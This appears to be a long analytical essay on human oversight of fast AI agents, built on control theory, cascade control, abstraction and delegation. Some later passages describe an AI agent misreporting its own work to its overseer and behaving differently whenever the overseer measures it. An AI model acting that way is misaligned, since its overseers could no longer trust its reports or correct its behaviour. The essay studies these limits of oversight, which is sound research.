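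In their method, the sensor usually reports only whether x is above or below zero, and the overseer's range shrinks. Every so often, the sensor uses a bit to report whether x is still inside the range. If it isn't, the overseer stops correcting and widens her range by a large factor at each step until the sensor confirms that x is inside again, and then she returns to normal. Zamani and Yang (2026), in *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints*, alternate similarly between stabilising and searching to handle disturbances about which the controller has no advance information, not even their maximum size. The error then stays in proportion to the disturbances that occur.

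Most processes have more than one variable. A linear system has certain directions in which it simply multiplies any deviation by a fixed factor at each step, and these factors are its *eigenvalues*. (Some are complex numbers, which describe oscillation, and only their size matters here.) Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, give the general form of the theorem, which several groups of researchers proved under various assumptions:

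bits per step > sum of log₂ |λ| over all eigenvalues λ with |λ| > 1

A system with eigenvalues 2, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3 needs more than 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. The last two add nothing because deviations in those directions die away without help. The same would be true of a thousand more like them, although an overseer who wanted those deviations to die away faster would need more information.

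If an error doubles every T seconds, the overseer needs more than 1/T bits per second, or one bit per doubling time, and the requirements for independent errors add up. Zheng and Meister estimate human throughput at ten bits per second, so a single error would have to double every tenth of a second to exhaust it. The size and speed of the process affect the requirement only through the number of growing errors and how fast they double.

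This is the best theoretical support for the view that a narrow channel can steer a great deal, but it assumes that the sensor sees the whole state and that both the sensor and the overseer know exactly how the system behaves. Every bit the sensor sends is therefore the most useful one available. An overseer reading raw logs at ten bits per second would learn much less that is useful than one receiving ten bits per second from such a sensor.

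### Noisy channels

Real channels lose and garble messages. For a simple class of one-variable systems, Kawan and Yüksel prove lower bounds on the channel *capacity* a controller needs, where capacity is the highest rate at which the channel can carry data reliably. But this definition allows a receiver to wait a long time before decoding a message, and an overseer can't wait while the error grows. Anant Sahai and Sanjoy Mitter therefore introduced a stricter measure, *anytime capacity*, which requires the chance that a message remains undecoded to fall faster than the error it describes grows.

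For an overseer who can't be present all the time, predictable absences are safer than random ones. Suppose errors double each step and the channel loses each message independently with probability p. A run of k losses has probability pᵏ and multiplies the squared error by 4ᵏ. If p is a quarter or more, the rare long runs make the average squared error grow without limit, no matter how many bits each delivered message carries. If the gaps are instead spread evenly enough, a formula of Kostina and colleagues implies that an overseer whose messages each have three possible values can go without them in up to about 37% of steps.

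### Delay and doubling time

If an error doubles every T seconds and a correction takes L seconds to land, the error grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/T)

A $1 error that doubles every minute grows to $1,024 in ten minutes and to more than $1 million in twenty. By the same formula, an overseer who can detect a $1 error and tolerate a $1,000 loss has just under ten doubling times to respond.

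Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, derive the same factor as a limit on every controller in a simplified model of stick balancing. Someone balancing a stick on her palm sees its position with some error and reacts about 0.3 seconds late. However she moves her hand, the error will in the worst case be amplified by at least this factor. By their formula, a stick 1.5 metres long has a doubling time of about 0.22 seconds, which gives a factor of 2.6. For a stick of 37.5 centimetres, which is harder to balance in practice, the doubling time is half as long and the factor is 6.7.

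The limit also depends on where she looks. It is 2.6 if she watches a point at least a metre up the long stick. If she watches a point only half a metre up, it rises about sixfold, to nearly 16, even though her reaction time is the same. The lower part of the stick can look almost still while the stick is swinging, so extra throughput would not help her if she used it only to watch that part more closely.

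Delay doesn't alter the minimum number of bits. Kostina and colleagues show that the same three messages per step stabilise the doubling process whether corrections take effect immediately or a fixed number of steps later. "Stable" is a weak promise, though, since it only means that errors don't grow for ever. With their formulas, for disturbances of at most B, the worst error comes out as follows:

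| Bits per step | Delay in steps | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3,071B |
| 10 | 10 | 2,049B |
| unlimited | 10 | 2,047B |
| 2 | 5 | 95B |
| 2 | 0 | 2B |

With a ten-step delay, unlimited throughput reduces the error by only a third. Halving the delay reduces it by 97%.

Delay and coarse signals both increase people's steering errors in the laboratory. *WheelCon* (2018) presents a steering game for studying human movement and gives a theoretical minimum for how far a player strays when her control loop carries R bits per step. Measured in units of the largest disturbance, the minimum is 1/(2ᴿ − 1), which is 1 for one bit and 1/7 for three bits. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (2019) reports experiments that added delay, coarser signals, or both to people's steering. Adding both increased error by roughly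 the sum of their separate effects. These experiments tested hand-eye coordination over fractions of a second, so they are weak evidence about a manager reading reports.

Which limit an overseer hits first depends on whether she faces a few fast errors or many slow ones. Two hypothetical cases illustrate this, each with an overseer who can handle ten bits per second. The number in the second case comes from the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic runs at once.

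| | One fast error | Many slow errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent errors | 1 | 30,000 |
| Doubling time | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Overseer's delay | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Throughput needed | 0.017 bits/s | 50 bits/s |
| Growth before a correction lands | 1,024 times | 1.4 times |

In the first case, she has 600 times the throughput she needs but still responds far too late. In the second, she is quick enough to correct any one error but can't keep up with all of them. Making errors grow more slowly, or not at all, works in both cases. Engineers do this by putting a fast inner control loop on the machine itself.

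### The CASE inequality

People who apply these results to AI usually start from Ashby's law. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for governing AI agents in large companies, turn it into a condition that a company must meet before it deploys its agents:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

V(human) is the variety of the human overseers, V(agents) is the peak variety of the agents' behaviour, and G is a multiplier, borrowed from the management theorist Stafford Beer, for tools such as automated triage and summaries. The paper argues that the agents' variety grows combinatorially as a company adds agents and tools, while people's variety stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

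That conclusion doesn't follow from Ashby's law, which includes a term for the outcome that the CASE inequality lacks. Suppose ten agents can each take 1,000 courses of action in a day, which gives 10³⁰ combinations. To match them all, an overseer with 1,000 responses would need tools that multiplied her variety by 10²⁷. But if the company's only concern is that no agent alters the payroll, there are two cases per agent, or 1,024 combinations. And if the software denies every agent access to the payroll, all 10³⁰ combinations lead to the same outcome and the overseer needs no responses, like the caretaker who left her heater on high.

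Telukunta and colleagues come close to making this point themselves. When they first write the condition in terms of entropy, they count only the behaviour that requires regulation, but they drop that qualification in the inequality above. The entropy version has a different flaw, because every overseer satisfies it. It requires the overseer's entropy to be at least H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight. That difference is the mutual information between A and O, which can never exceed the entropy of O. Even an overseer who does exactly the same thing whatever happens meets the condition, since her entropy and the mutual information are both zero.

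One could defend the main inequality by letting G include everything that stops some behaviour from mattering, such as the lock on the payroll. The inequality would then be true, but only because G would be whatever number balances the two sides, so a company could hardly use it to decide whether to deploy. Dewhurst made the same complaint about Ashby's law. The inequality also leaves out latency, so an overseer with plenty of variety could satisfy it and still respond an hour too late.

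The concern behind the inequality is more convincing than the inequality. Agents that share tools and memory can cause one another new kinds of trouble, so the range of behaviour that matters may well grow faster than the number of agents. In an invented but plausible case described by Telukunta and colleagues, an agent that sorts support tickets mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in shared memory. Other agents then lock accounts and quarantine devices, and staff receive thousands of tickets that each look reasonable but all result from the same mistake.

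For cases like that, a more useful quantity in their paper is k, the average number of further errors that each error causes. They recommend keeping k below 1 even under the heaviest load. This quantity is close to the growth factor in the data-rate theorem. If k is 0.5, one mistake leads to two in total, including itself, and the cascade dies out without intervention. If k is 2, the number of new errors doubles every round, and the overseer again needs one bit per doubling and must respond within a few rounds. A company could estimate k by planting errors in a test system and counting the errors that follow, but it could not easily estimate the variety of everything its agents might do.

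### Where AI agents break the assumptions

The theorems about growing errors assume that the controller knows how the process behaves. In the doubling example, she knows that the factor is 2. If she knew only that it was between 1.9 and 2.1, an error of exactly 100 now could be anything from 190 to 210 at the next step, and she would need extra bits to resolve this. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) works out the exact minimum for one-variable systems of this kind. *Stabilization of uncertain systems using quantized and lossy observations* (2015) adds lost messages, and finds that more uncertainty about the process requires both a higher data rate and fewer losses. Even Zamani and Yang, who assume nothing about the disturbances, give the controller the equations of the system. Nobody has such equations for an AI agent, or an agreed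 list of the variables that would go into them. The real requirement is therefore probably higher than a calculation from doubling times would suggest, and we don't know by how much.

The theorems in their simple form also assume linearity, meaning that a deviation twice as large behaves in the same way at twice the size. Kawan and Yüksel point out that what holds near the target in a linear system holds everywhere. In a nonlinear system, keeping the state near a point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems, and a linear approximation that works well for the first is almost useless for the last. Nonlinearity could make an overseer's job easier or harder. It could be easier because some errors stop growing. An agent that keeps buying the wrong thing stops when its budget runs out, whereas an error in the linear model would keep doubling.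 It could be harder because some errors can't be reversed. The linear theory allows a correction of any size, so even an error of 3,071B is recoverable under it, but no correction can undo a leaked password or a payment to a thief.

The results for disturbances of limited size hold for the worst possible sequence, so they cover an enemy who chooses each disturbance to do the most harm. They don't cover an enemy who writes the messages the controller receives. In every theorem here that has a sensor, the sensor is honest, and in the data-rate theorem it also reports whatever is most useful to the controller. An AI agent that summarises its own work for the overseer takes over the sensor's job. If it misreports, the overseer will correct for a state that doesn't exist, and a faster channel would deliver the false reports sooner. The data-rate minimum applies only to information that the overseer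 has independent reason to trust.

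## How do slow control loops direct fast ones in machines and nervous systems?

When an error grows quickly, engineers usually add a second, faster controller to hold some quantity at a target, and the slow controller only chooses the target. The target is called the *setpoint*. The fast controller and what it measures form the *inner loop*, the slow controller runs the *outer loop*, and the whole arrangement is called *cascade control*. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, counts it among the standard tools of industry. It has been studied since at least the 1950s, when Franks and Worley (1956), in *Quantitative analysis of cascade control*, compared it with single-loop control on an analogue computer. Human reflexes and some recent robots work in a similar way.

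### Two loops on a water tank

ISA, a professional society for automation engineers, explains cascade control with the example of a water tank that drains at a varying rate and is refilled through a valve. A single controller could measure the water level and adjust the valve. But the flow through the valve also depends on the pressure behind it, and if that pressure drops, the controller responds only after the level has fallen.

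ISA's version adds a flow meter and a second controller. The level controller now sets a target flow, say 20 litres a minute, instead of moving the valve itself. The flow controller moves the valve until the meter reads 20. If the level falls because someone is drawing more water, the level controller raises the target to 22. If the supply pressure drops, the flow controller opens the valve wider within seconds, and the level hardly changes.

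An online lesson titled *cascade control* describes the slow controller as delegating to the fast one. In its example, a fast controller regulates the temperature of the air entering a dryer, and a slower one regulates the temperature further along. As long as the fast controller works, changes in the incoming air never affect the slow one.

A fast inner loop saves the outer loop a lot of work, but it can also hide faults. Michael Brown, a retired specialist in control loops, describes a plant where the valve at times moved erratically, yet the flow stayed close enough to its setpoint for the temperature controller above it. Brown rightly presents this as a success for cascade control, but someone watching only the temperature would not have learned that the valve needed repair.

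### A drone with numbers

In a simple model, two loops control a drone that is one metre short of its target position. The outer loop measures position and sets the velocity, in metres per second, to twice the remaining distance in metres. If the drone always flew at exactly this velocity, 63% of the remaining distance would disappear every 0.5 seconds. The inner loop measures velocity 500 times a second and adjusts the motors so that 63% of any gap between actual and set velocity disappears in 0.1 seconds. These times are the loops' *response times*.

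| Time | Distance left | Velocity set by outer loop | Actual velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 m | 2.00 m/s | 0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.93 m | 1.86 m/s | 1.22 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.79 m | 1.57 m/s | 1.52 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.39 m | 0.78 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.01 m | 0.01 m/s | 0.02 m/s |

The drone takes about 0.2 seconds to reach the set velocity, then flies slightly too fast because the setpoint keeps falling. It still arrives without overshooting.

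Suppose the drone has arrived and a gust changes its velocity by 1 m/s. The inner loop removes 95% of that change within 0.3 seconds. Even if the outer loop did nothing, the drone would end up only about 10 centimetres out of place. So the outer loop only has to correct a small position error that is no longer growing.

### Why the inner loop has to be several times faster

The outer loop's rule, "velocity equals twice the distance", ignores motors, propellers and air, and treats the drone as an object that moves at whatever velocity it is given. This simplification is called *timescale separation*. If the fast part of a system settles long before the slow part changes much, we can replace the fast part's equations with the value it settles at. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives the standard warning that a proof that the simplified system is stable doesn't automatically carry over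 to the real one. The usual remedy is to keep the two speeds far enough apart.

Engineers have rules of thumb for how far. APMonitor's *Quiz on Feedforward and Cascade Control* accepts an inner loop at least three times as fast as the outer one, and warns that twice as fast is generally too slow. Control Global's *Cascade control recommendation tips* (2014) recommends four times or more, and *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) at least five. The model drone shows where such numbers come from. Its inner response time stays at 0.1 seconds while the outer loop becomes more impatient:

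| Outer response time | Ratio to inner | Overshoot past the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 | none |
| 0.4 s | 4 | none |
| 0.2 s | 2 | 4% |
| 0.1 s | 1 | 16% |
| 0.025 s | 1/4 | 44% |

When the ratio is too low, the setpoint changes before the drone has reached the previous one. The drone is still speeding up when it should be braking, so it flies past the target, then does the same in the other direction.

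In this model the swings always die out, but a real drone has to tilt before it can speed up, which adds another lag. If that lag is also 0.1 seconds, the outer loop's response time has to be at least 0.68 seconds to avoid overshoot. Below 0.05 seconds, the swings grow until the drone crashes. If the inner loop is too slow, Control Global's remedy is to limit how fast the outer controller changes the setpoint so that the inner loop can keep up.

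The rules compare response times, which are different from loop rates. A flow controller may complete a thousand cycles a second and still need a minute to bring a large valve to the right position, and the outer loop has to allow for that minute.

The ratio is also only a design rule. *Sensitivity-conditioning* (2021) shows how to keep a cascade stable without separating the speeds, by adding terms that compensate for the movement of the setpoint. In the drone, the outer loop would send the target velocity plus a correction for how fast that target is changing. The gap between actual and target velocity would then shrink at the inner loop's own pace, however quickly the target moves. But designing the correction requires knowing how the inner loop responds, whereas the ordinary rule only requires that loop to be fast.

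A chain of controllers can span a large difference in speed even if each is only modestly slower than the one below. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides on industrial plants, describes five levels above the valves: a manager, a process engineer, an operator with optimising software, a layer of advanced control, and simple automatic loops at the bottom. If each level is ten times slower than the one below and the bottom loops settle in ten seconds, the manager's response time is about 28 hours. Aguirre's chief executive, who runs at 1/50th of her company's speed, could be connected to it by three steps of a factor of five, with two levels of management in between. Vinge's ratio of a million would take nine such steps. This only works if every level does what the level above it sets, so it addresses the difference in speed but not disobedience.

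### Planning for a simpler robot

In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) try to turn this practical knowledge into a theory. They start from a pattern that recurs in aircraft, power grids, robots and nervous systems, in which a slow top layer makes decisions ("visit these two places"), a middle layer plans a path, and a fast bottom layer follows it. In a robot, the bottom layer often runs on the motor controllers at more than a thousand cycles a second. They derive the layers by writing down the whole control problem, giving each layer its own copy of the robot's state, and then relaxing the requirement that the copies agree exactly. The difference between the planned and actual paths is the *tracking error*.

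One of their theorems, adapted from earlier work, says when a planner may safely ignore most of the robot. The planner pretends that the robot is a point that moves at any velocity it receives, and limits how fast it may approach an obstacle to α times the remaining gap. With α equal to 1 per second, the point may approach at 3 m/s from three metres away and at 1 m/s from one metre, so it never hits anything. The real robot has mass, and its velocity differs at first from the safe one. Suppose the onboard controller shrinks this difference at a rate λ, so that after t seconds the fraction left is at most e^(−λt). Then the real robot also stays clear of the obstacle, provided that λ is greater than α and that

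starting gap ≥ starting velocity error / (λ − α)

For α = 1 and a starting error of 2 m/s, the numbers are as follows:

| Inner rate λ (per second) | Starting gap needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 2 m |
| 1.1 | 20 m |
| 1 or less | no guarantee |

A slower inner loop can still be safe if the planner leaves more room, but the theorem gives no guarantee once the inner loop is no faster than the outer one.

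The same simple rule worked on a drone and a four-legged robot, which move in very different ways. Each had a controller that followed a given velocity well, and the planner needed no other information about the machine. For another four-legged robot, whose state takes 36 numbers to describe, the planner used ten.

Matni and colleagues also report a case in which the fast controller could not ensure safety alone. A four-legged robot called ANYmal had to walk across stepping stones. With the foot-placement rule in both the planner and the fast controller, the robot didn't miss a stone in 140 steps. It failed five times with the rule only in the fast controller and six times with the rule only in the planner. These counts are small, but the result makes sense. A fast controller doesn't look far ahead, so it can reach a position from which no good step exists, and a planner can't correct a foot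 that is already slipping.

The theory has large gaps, which its authors acknowledge. Its main derivation leaves out both disturbances and errors in the robot model. It also gives no method for deciding how many layers a system should have or what information should pass between them.

### Steering down a bumpy trail

A mountain biker faces a problem similar to the drone's. She sees a bend well before she reaches it but feels a bump only when the wheel hits it. For *Diversity-enabled sweet spots*, the 2019 paper on steering, Yorie Nakahira and colleagues built a computer game to find out how people handle both at once. Players turned a steering wheel to follow a winding trail that scrolled down a screen. A motor simulated bumps by pushing the wheel for half a second at a time. Four people played with bumps alone, with bends alone, and with both.

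If planning handles the bends and reflexes handle the bumps, and neither disturbs the other, then the error when bends and bumps occur together should equal the sum of the errors from each alone. The combined error roughly matched that sum. The two had a correlation of 0.57 and did not differ significantly. This is only limited support, because a correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation, and a test on four players could easily miss a real difference.

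In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the effect of the wheel by up to 0.4 seconds or showed players up to 0.8 seconds more of the trail ahead. They also made the steering coarser, down to a single bit, which leaves only two positions to choose between. These are the experiments behind the earlier finding that delay and coarseness add up. They fit a simple model that adds a term for delay to *WheelCon*'s minimum for a coarse signal. In the same units, the worst error is at least

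max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1)

R is again the number of bits per step. T is the total delay in steps minus the advance warning, so it is negative when the warning is longer than the delay. A few values show how differently the two terms behave:

| Situation | Bits per step | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Response comes 3 steps late | 2 | 3.33 |
| Response comes 3 steps late | 5 | 3.03 |
| Warning covers the delay | 2 | 0.33 |
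| Warning covers the delay | 5 | 0.03 |

Again, extra bits hardly help a controller that responds late. With enough warning, the delay term disappears, and a slow but precise controller can make the error almost arbitrarily small. A slow planner can therefore succeed by working on the part of the problem it can foresee. Delay also does less harm here than in the doubling processes of the data-rate theorem. In the biking model, an uncorrected error stays the same size, so each step of delay adds a fixed amount to the error instead of multiplying it.

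Nerves seem to reflect this division of labour. A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few thick fibres, which are fast, or many thin ones, which together carry more information but more slowly. The optic nerve has about a million thin fibres, and the visual loop that steers the eyes takes roughly 100 milliseconds. The nerve from the balance organs of the inner ear has 20,000 much thicker fibres, and its reflex moves the eyes in about 10 milliseconds. Nakahira and colleagues suggest a test anyone can try. If you hold your head still and wave your hand from side to side in front of your eyes, the hand begins to blur at one or two waves a second. If you hold the hand still and shake your head instead, the hand stays sharp at much higher speeds, because the reflex corrects for the head's movement without waiting for vision.

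Sarma, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Feedback in Biological Control*, restate the biking model and report that the best possible design for it is two separate controllers. One handles bumps, the other handles the trail, and the muscles receive the sum of their commands. Engineers could design each controller without considering the other. But this depends on the player sitting in a chair, where the bumps push the wheel without shaking her view of the trail. On a real trail, bumps could also shake her view, and then a failure of the fast layer would also degrade the information the planner uses. Nakahira and colleagues point out that the two errors might then no longer simply add.

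### A few choices a second

Boxuan Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* uses the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube to explain how about ten bits of decision a second can produce the coordinated movement of ten fingers. At any moment the solver faces only a few high-level choices, such as which face to turn, which memorised sequence to use, or whether to change strategy, and makes them a few times a second. Practised motor programs, the spinal cord and the cerebellum handle finger placement, grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch. The cube's mechanism also helps, because it allows the faces to turn only in certain ways.

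Each of a Rubik's cube's six faces can make a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn, giving 18 possible moves. A free choice among 18 moves carries about 4.2 bits, so between two and three such choices a second amount to about ten bits per second. A solver who chooses a memorised sequence of eight turns makes all eight with one choice.

This lower layer has to be built first. Nakahira and colleagues describe how practice moves a skill into it. Beginners at overarm throwing think about when to let go of the ball, while experts leave the timing to fast control of finger force and can attend to something else. Experts can therefore do much more with the ten bits a second, even if their rate of choice hasn't changed.

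Jiang doubts that a brain-computer interface, a device that reads or stimulates nerve cells directly, would raise that rate a thousandfold if it had a thousand times more electrodes. Some people hope it would, because they think slow hands and a slow mouth hold back a fast mind. Jiang's main objection is that the next choice has to form before any device can transmit it. A device also picks up much that the person doesn't mean to say, which may include a word that is active in the brain's language system as one of several candidates, or a movement she prepares and then cancels. Someone has to select and confirm what counts as her message, and this limits the useful rate even as the device improves. Jiang also cites evidence from evolution, in which mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume while the frequencies of their main rhythms stayed much the same, possibly because the muscles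 they control kept the same pace.

Jiang expects brain interfaces to bring real gains at first, especially for people with paralysis, who could go from a few commands such as "left" and "click" to continuous control of a robotic arm, but doubts that increases of several orders of magnitude are possible. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and Jiang concedes that nobody has measured whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans than behaviour reveals. The strongest point seems to be that an interface could work faster by acting on decoded intentions without waiting for the person to confirm them, but the decoder would then be making some of the person's decisions.

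### A robot with two speeds

Several robots now put a language model at the top of such a hierarchy.

*GR00T N1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a controller for humanoid robots in which a slow network directs a fast one. The slow network, a vision-language model, takes in camera images and a written instruction and runs at 10 cycles a second. It feeds a second network that produces 120 motor actions a second. An instruction such as "put the cucumber in the basket" has 30 characters, or about 30 bits at Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, which is three seconds of a person's throughput at 10 bits a second. If the robot needs ten seconds to carry out the instruction, the fast network produces 1,200 motor actions from it.

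The fast network responds to the world less often than the ratio of 12 between the two rates suggests. It produces actions in batches of 16, and each batch takes 63.9 milliseconds to compute. If it computes one batch at a time, it can take account of new information at most about 16 times a second, and in between it carries out actions it has already planned. At 120 actions a second, a batch lasts 133 milliseconds, so the next one can be ready before it ends.

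GR00T N1 also differs from the tank and the drone in what passes between the levels. An engineer can read a setpoint such as 20 litres a minute and check both controllers against it. In GR00T N1, the slow model passes on a long list of numbers from one of its middle layers, and NVIDIA trained the two networks together so that the fast one would learn to use them. Taking the numbers from a middle layer rather than the final one made computation faster and the robots more successful. But an engineer can't read these numbers as a setpoint, so it is harder to tell whether a robot dropped a cucumber because of a bad instruction or bad execution.

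### Which of the conditions hold for AI agents?

In all these cases, the slow controller depends on the inner loop being stable, tracking its setpoint and having no aims of its own. A large difference in speed doesn't prevent control, and cascade control requires one. Aguirre's imagined employee runs a thousand times faster than his boss, which would suit an inner loop well.

However, the fast loop has to settle quickly, not just act quickly. An AI agent may write code far faster than a person and still need six hours to finish a task. An overseer who changes the instructions every half hour runs into the same problem as the drone, because each new instruction arrives while the agent is still rebuilding the program to suit the last one. By the rule of thumb, she should leave a day or more between major changes of direction, or give the agent smaller tasks. An agent with an open-ended task,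 such as increasing sales, may never settle, in which case the rule gives her no guidance.

An engineer can easily test a motor's stability by changing the setpoint and watching whether the motor settles. A single agent with a definite task and a fixed budget would probably pass a similar test, since it either finishes or runs out of money. It is less certain that a group of agents would pass. In the earlier support-ticket example, each agent behaved reasonably given what it found in shared memory, but the group still locked accounts because of one mistake.

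It is harder to establish that an agent is tracking its owner's instruction. The level controller's setpoint is a complete instruction, and a meter measures the quantity it specifies. "Make me some money" is incomplete, and no meter shows how far the agent has strayed from what its owner would have approved. Programmers come closer when they ask an agent to make a set of automated tests pass, but a program can pass its tests and still not work.

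The last condition needs a qualification, because a good inner loop doesn't follow every command. ANYmal's fast controller applied its foothold rule regardless of what the planner sent. That is acceptable because engineers chose the rule, know what it is, and put the same rule in the planner. The aims Christiano worries about are different because nobody chose them. We don't know how common such aims are in the agents that companies use now.

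Cascade control can tolerate some error in the inner loop. Suppose the flow meter on the tank reads 5% too high, so the inner loop always delivers too little water. The level falls, and the level controller raises the flow setpoint until the level recovers, even though the inner loop never delivers the flow it is set to. This works because the level controller has its own sensor and the error is steady. An agent that behaved differently whenever the overseer measured the result would violate both assumptions. The overseer could keep adjusting the agent's instructions indefinitely without correcting its behavior between measurements.

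## Can an overseer state its goals in advance and delegate the rest?

A setpoint of 20 litres a minute fully specifies a flow controller's task. People who delegate to other people are rarely that exact. They state a goal, add a few rules and expect the other person to work out the rest. If overseers could do the same with AI agents, the argument for loss of control would be much weaker, because its specification premise is that an overseer can't write instructions as fast as the process meets situations that need them.

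### What an early instruction saves

At Zheng and Meister's estimate of ten bits per second, a person who works eight hours a day for 250 days sends

10 × 3,600 × 8 × 250 = 72 million bits

or nine megabytes a year. At five bits a word, that is 14.4 million words. Some AI developers write down principles for their models to follow. The table compares documents of three possible lengths with that yearly total.

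| Length of the principles | Information | Time to send | Share of a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 15,000 bits | 25 minutes | 0.02% |
| 30,000 words | 150,000 bits | 4 hours 10 minutes | 0.2% |
| 300,000 words | 1.5 million bits | 42 hours | 2% |

These times are for copying out a finished text. Composing one takes far longer, since the writers have to think of cases, argue about them and revise. But the width of the channel clearly doesn't limit them, and their latency doesn't matter either, at least for the cases the text covers.

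An instruction saves the overseer more time the more often agents use it. "Refund any order under $50 that the customer returns within 30 days" is twelve words, or about 60 bits, and takes six seconds to send. If a million requests arrive, answering each one with a separate yes or no could take up to a million bits, or nearly 28 hours of sending, and the overseer would have to read the requests first. A rule of L bits saves bits once it has replaced more than L/b decisions of b bits each. Customers can still get different answers, because the agent checks the price and date of each order. In Ashby's terms, the variety in the responses comes from what the agent observes, so the overseer doesn't have to supply it.

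Shared context shortens the message further, since a message only has to carry what the recipient couldn't have predicted. Suppose an assistant must book one of 1,024 possible itineraries. A stranger needs ten bits to identify the right one. An assistant who has booked his employer's travel for years, and gives the right itinerary a 50% chance before she speaks, needs only one bit, so she can just say "The usual, but a day later." The risk is that a new assistant given the same message may book the wrong itinerary, and neither of them could tell from the message that he had misunderstood.

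No set of instructions covers everything, though. Suppose the agents make a million decisions a day and one in 100,000 involves a new kind of case that no rule covers. If the overseer needs half an hour to think through each of these ten cases, she spends five hours a day on them and can keep up. If one decision in 10,000 involves a new kind of case, she needs fifty hours a day and falls behind. The specification premise therefore depends on how often new kinds of situation arise. These could be a small fraction of all situations, and they should become rarer as her rulebook grows, unless the world or the agents keep changing. The overseer also relies on the agents to recognize new kinds of case and refer them to her.

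### When a summary is enough to steer by

The overseer also needs to know how things are going, but a full description would be more than she could take in. An *abstraction* keeps what matters for a decision and drops the rest. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence, worked out one set of conditions under which this is safe. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak. Each part then behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long period the others affect it only through totals or averages.

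Simon's example was a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, while a difference between rooms halves every ten hours.

| Time | Room A's two cubicles | Room B's two cubicles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 26.0 and 18.0 | 20.0 and 12.0 |
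| 1 hour | 21.9 and 21.7 | 16.3 and 16.1 |
| 10 hours | 20.5 and 20.5 | 17.5 and 17.5 |

After an hour, one thermometer per room shows nearly everything, so someone who adjusts the heating twice a day can ignore the cubicles. In a building with 100 rooms of 50 cubicles each, she reads 100 numbers instead of 5,000.

At the start, though, room A's average of 22 degrees describes neither of its cubicles, so a summary can mislead an overseer who acts before the parts have settled. It can also mislead her if someone cuts a hole between cubicles in different rooms, because heat then flows along a path that the room averages leave out. A shared memory connects agents in the same way. In the earlier support-ticket example, one agent's mistake reached agents with quite different jobs, and a separate report on each team would have shown only that everyone was busy.

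Nonlinearity is another difficulty. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls it a problem for near-decomposability and notes that Simon's original 1962 account didn't include it. Averages work for the building because heat flow is proportional to the difference in temperature, so a cubicle two degrees too warm offsets one two degrees too cold. But if a pipe freezes and bursts in the coldest cubicle, warmth elsewhere doesn't offset the damage. Similarly, an average loss of $10 per customer could mean that everyone lost $10 or that one customer in a thousand lost $10,000, and a company would respond very differently to the two. In a chaotic system, small differences at the bottom grow into large ones at the top, so a summary that omits them soon becomes inaccurate.

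Simon thought most complex systems in nature were nearly decomposable, but he acknowledged that people might overlook the exceptions because those are too hard to understand. An overseer working from summaries has the same reason for doubt, because she will know most about the parts of the process that are easy to summarise.

### Formal and real authority

An overseer who delegates usually keeps the right to overrule. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call this right *formal authority* and distinguish it from *real authority*, which is effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board. Those executives, in turn, often approve whatever their divisions propose.

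In their model, a manager and a subordinate choose one project or none. All the projects look alike at first, and some would be very bad. Each person can put effort into finding out what the projects would yield. The manager succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only he succeeds, he recommends his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how well his choices suit her. She accepts it, because a blind choice of her own might be one of the bad ones. If neither succeeds, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

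EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort

His effort is a similar burden to him, and it is wasted whenever she is also informed, because she then picks her own favourite. So the more closely she investigates, the less effort he makes. The model's main trade-off is that giving the subordinate more real authority encourages his initiative but reduces the manager's control.

The figures below come from a simplified version with B = 100 and invented costs, chosen so that e = 1 − E. They show what happens as the manager gets busier and the cost of her attention rises.

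| Agreement (α) | Cost to her of being sure | She is informed | His choice goes through | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 20% | 64% | 68 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 10% | 81% | 73 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 78% | 5% | 43 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 47% | 28% | 36 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 28% | 52% | 33 |

When a manager and her subordinate largely agree, she gains from being too busy to investigate, because the subordinate does much more of the work. When they don't, the same overload reduces her payoff by nearly a quarter. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm that chooses the best number of subordinates for each manager will always overload her somewhat, because overload makes her promise not to interfere believable.

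That benefit may not carry over to AI. A human subordinate may stop looking for good ideas if the boss keeps overruling him, but a language model has no obvious reason to stop. If the subordinate's effort didn't depend on the boss's, making it harder for the boss to pay attention could only leave her worse off.

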